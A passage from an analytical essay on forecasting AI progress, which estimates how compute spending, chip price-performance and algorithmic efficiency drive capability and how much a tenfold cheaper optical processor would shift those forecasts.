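The annual growth rates for spending and chips multiply to 5.2, close to the 5 for training compute, although they cover different years. Including the rate for algorithms, effective compute grows about 18-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending and algorithms each contribute about 43% of this growth, and chips only 14%.

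To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. It calculated computing power by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in its numbers, so doubling the speed by switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doesn't count as a gain. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take seven years. Growth over a longer period was similar, since NVIDIA's GB300 does about 37 times as much per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which works out to 49% a year.

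These figures use peak speeds and chip prices, and exclude the rest of the server. A processor with fast arithmetic but slow memory access would do better on this measure than in a training run.

The algorithmic rate is much less certain. Whitfill and colleagues infer it from the progress they can't attribute to compute, using results from only two model families. Within their interval, a tenfold gain from algorithms could take from eight months to three and a half years.

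According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No closed frontier model of 2026 appears to have a well-documented public estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the fivefold trend has continued. Some older figures are indirect. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, so that figure can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores.

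### From compute to benchmark scores

Scaling laws are the oldest link between compute and capability. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a language model's loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, when the model's size suited the compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The relationship is fairly reliable, but loss measures how well a model predicts text, so a forecaster also has to estimate what a model with 11% lower loss could do.

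Benchmarks measure that more directly, but each one stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way around this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Suppose D is 150 and a is 0.2. A model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 160 would score 88%. Because most models have taken several benchmarks, the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both.

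The index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, so the same increase in compute doesn't always raise the index by the same number of points.

A tenfold increase in effective compute takes a little under ten months at the current rate. If growth in effective compute explained all the progress, a tenfold increase would add about 11 points at the recent pace of progress and 5 at the older one. The top three models in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September 2026 were within 4 points of one another. Single scores are also imprecise. The interval Epoch AI gave for GPT-5.2 was 8 points wide, or about seven months of progress.

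GPT-5 illustrates the weak link between training compute and capability. Each earlier GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI didn't continue the pattern, so a forecast based on it alone would have been wrong about how OpenAI improved its next model.

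### From compute to time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues link the horizon to compute in two steps. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

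Y ∝ (A × C)^γ.

They estimate γ at about 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but hardly in algorithms. In the second step, better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If experiments and training both grow in step with a developer's total research compute, then

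growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

In the model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When the model also includes human researchers, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead.

The model can also estimate the effect of cheaper hardware. If only the final training run gets ten times the compute, the horizon becomes 10^0.454 = 2.8 times as long, equivalent to about 11 months of progress at a doubling time of seven months. If experiments also get ten times the compute, researchers find better algorithms too. With λ/β at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that the paper cites, the horizon eventually becomes 7.7 times as long, equivalent to about 21 months of progress. A processor that could train only the final model would therefore miss almost half of the benefit.

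The evidence for these values is limited. The fit uses 30 data points, most of them inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains from compute seem to level off slightly in the largest models. Time horizons have also started growing faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, the two gains would be worth about four and nine months. If compute growth didn't speed up as much as horizon growth did, the model's strict proportionality no longer holds. This will be hard to settle because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

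The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates time horizons using effective compute and adds a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do much of AI research, they speed up algorithmic progress, which further increases effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this loop by assuming that experimental compute, not labor, limits research. A hardware gain before such a loop started would bring the whole process forward by some months. After it started, software might improve so quickly that a tenfold hardware gain would make little difference to the timing, unless a lack of compute still limited experiments.

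In an earlier forecast of this kind, the 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system by comparison with the human brain, then projected when somebody could afford it. According to a commenter on a GPT-4-era essay by Brian, the forecast relies on compute efficiency continuing to improve as it had for decades. A smooth trend like this can include new kinds of hardware, since past gains included the move from CPUs to GPUs, but it spreads the gains over many years and leaves out a possible sudden jump.

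### What a tenfold cheaper operation is worth

A tenfold fall in the cost of an operation equals 5.8 years of ordinary chip progress. Training compute grows tenfold in only 1.4 years because developers also spend more. In a forecast that already assumes this growth, the fall in cost would bring each level of training compute forward by at most 1.4 years. It would bring each level of effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, forward by less than ten months.

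These figures are based on the whole cost falling tenfold. If the arithmetic alone becomes ten times cheaper, the remaining costs limit the gain, just as they limit the energy savings from optical arithmetic.

| Arithmetic's share of cost | Overall gain | Equivalent growth in training compute | Equivalent chip progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10× | 17 months | 5.8 years |
| 90% | 5.3× | 12 months | 4.2 years |
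| 70% | 2.7× | 7 months | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 1.8× | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| 30% | 1.4× | 2 months | 0.8 years |

The lower rows are probably more realistic, because the cost of computing includes memory, networks, buildings and power as well as the circuits that multiply, and companies have other costs too. Epoch AI estimates that compute accounts for 57 to 70% of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, as Awesome Capital (2026) reports. In 2025, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion total on compute. If arithmetic made up 70% of that compute bill, it would be 49% of Anthropic's total spending.

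Saving only energy would be worth much less. An optical processor that matched an H100 in cost and speed but used a tenth of the energy would cut the whole server's power use by about 49%. Electricity is about 5% of the total cost, so this would save 2.4%, an amount by which training compute grows in six days. A developer short of power could instead fit 1.9 times as much computing into the same site, which equals five months of growth.

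### How the arrival year changes the gain

Makers of new processors usually compare them with the GPUs on sale at the time. If a future optical processor does ten times as much computation per dollar as the chips sold at the end of 2026, its lead will shrink while engineers are still developing it. The table shows the lead that would remain if ordinary chips kept improving by 49% a year and the optical design stayed the same. It also shows how long training compute would take to grow by the same factor as the remaining lead, both at its present growth rate and at a slower one.

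| Optical processor arrives at the end of | Lead over ordinary chips by then | Worth at 5× a year | Worth at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10× | 17 months | 30 months |
| 2028 | 4.5× | 11 months | 20 months |
| 2030 | 2.0× | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2032 | 0.9× | Nothing | Nothing |

The electronic precedents suggest that the first large optical training run would take place between 2032 and 2035. By then, GPUs would have caught up with an optical processor that is ten times better than today's GPUs. If chips improved by 36% a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's interval, the optical processor would keep its lead until 2034. The table is somewhat pessimistic because better memory and converters would improve optical processors too. Still, a useful claim about an optical processor has to include a comparison with the chips expected in the year it is delivered.

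If the lead is instead tenfold over chips sold at the same time, the gain would still arrive gradually, because factories have to expand and developers have to move their software. If the gain were spread evenly over five years, it would multiply each year's growth by 1.58, so training compute would grow 7.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. Forecasts for dates before the first deliveries wouldn't change.

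### Limits on money, power and chips

Developers now find it hard to increase spending on compute at the old rate, so cheaper arithmetic matters more. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that investment in AI chips and data centers would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output.

Leading developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple would require total investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only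 if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Financing doesn't seem to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached this conclusion in August from Anthropic's plans for new infrastructure, and Anthropic's spending has kept rising since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If investment stopped growing, a chip that did ten times as much computing per dollar on every workload would let the computing power bought each year keep growing fourfold annually for another 20 months.

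But buyers might not get the full saving at first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the supply of AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, even though chips had improved. In a shortage like this, the maker of a cheap optical processor could charge nearly as much as NVIDIA for the same work and keep most of the saving as profit.

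A large cost advantage at one company can take years to affect the average price of computing. Google's chips are a partial precedent. At the end of 2025, a TPU v6e did about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300 on Epoch AI's measure. The measure compares Google's cost of obtaining its own chip with the price NVIDIA charges customers, so it exaggerates the technical difference. Despite Google's advantage, most of the industry's money continued to go to NVIDIA.

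Optics is more promising as a way to save power. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, so a site with more efficient chips can gain capacity sooner than one that has to wait for a new grid connection. Colossus 2 has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, while Epoch AI puts New Carlisle, which has slightly more electrical power, at roughly 700,000. Much of the difference comes from the generation of chips at each site. The difference is about as large as the gain that the power calculation gave for an optical processor, and developers achieved it with ordinary electronic chips.

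The chip shortage gives less reason to adopt optical processors. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the silicon that does the calculations, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Optical processors also need both, so they would ease the shortage only if they did more work than GPUs with each unit of memory and packaging.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Growth in training compute could slow even if budgets keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that developers have made training runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, which has contributed about a third of the growth in compute. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth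 in compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. A tenfold gain in compute would then equal 1.8 years of growth instead of 1.4.

Whitfill and colleagues studied a larger slowdown. They took OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate continued afterward. In their model, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

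The researchers assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so better hardware would change their forecast directly. If total compute were doubling every year, a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar would equal 3.3 years of growth. If spending stopped growing, the same gain would equal 5.8 years of chip progress. It could cancel much of the predicted delay, but only if it applied to the whole cost and arrived before the milestone. If it applied to only half the cost, it would equal ten months of growth with compute doubling every year.

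Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that 10,000 times as much of this training brings the same benefit as 100 times as much computing when the model answers. Developers could manage the early increases because they started from a very low base, but Ord expects further ones to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then have to come from letting models reason for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them.

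If Ord is right, cheaper inference becomes more valuable relative to cheaper training. At the same ratio, ten times as much inference would match 100 times as much reinforcement learning. This matters for optical processors because their makers mostly target inference. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of any given capability falls quickly.

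The price data support the second part of that reply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the cost of inference equals 12 to 17 months of decline. The decline reflects better algorithms and smaller profits as well as better chips.

Inference has also improved in ways that FLOP counts don't capture. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A processor that only sped up arithmetic would help inference less than its speed suggested, and optical links or better memory might help more.

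### Is new hardware a neglected surprise?

Standard forecasts could easily miss a change in hardware. Whitfill and colleagues extend the price trend of recent years, and Epoch AI's trend averages over the chips companies bought, so neither method could detect a new kind of computer before people started buying it. If Optalysys had delivered its promised desktop machine by 2020, forecasts of this kind would have been badly wrong within a few years.

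Past progress gives this worry some support, since even ordinary chips improve in bursts. The average chip bought in 2025 did 91% more computation per dollar than the 2024 average, after a gain of only 23% the year before. Someone extrapolating the trend in mid-2024 would have badly underestimated the gains of the next 18 months. Brian's essay made a similar mistake when it argued that the big gains from specialized hardware were mostly over and that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. Its point that some gains can happen only once was reasonable, but designers found new ones.

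The hardware improvement since 2024 came from GPUs, as did most of the earlier gains. On the evidence so far, a forecaster who worries about hardware surprises should watch the next few generations of GPUs and TPUs at least as closely as optics. Spending matters more than either, since training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and Epoch AI attributes most of this growth to larger budgets. An unexpected halt in investment would therefore change a forecast more than a good new chip would.

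The 14% share of growth that comes from chips understates their importance. Cheaper chips also let researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, and they make a larger budget more attractive because each dollar buys more compute. But these indirect benefits depend on a processor that researchers can use for many kinds of experiment. A device that only ran finished models would provide them mainly by freeing GPUs for research.

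A tenfold faster processor could be worth far more than 1.4 years if training came to depend on long chains of small updates. Branwen suggests hedging against this change in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, which points out that most important scientific calculations already have this form and that deep learning is unusual in dividing so well among many chips. But Branwen considers the change unlikely, and small updates don't suit optical processors.

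Under present training methods, a small chance of an optical breakthrough barely changes the average forecast. If the chance of a tenfold reduction in total cost before 2035 were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average shift in training compute would be 0.1 × 17 months, or about seven weeks. The uncertainty about algorithms alone is many times as large. If compute grew only twofold a year, the average shift would rise to about four months.
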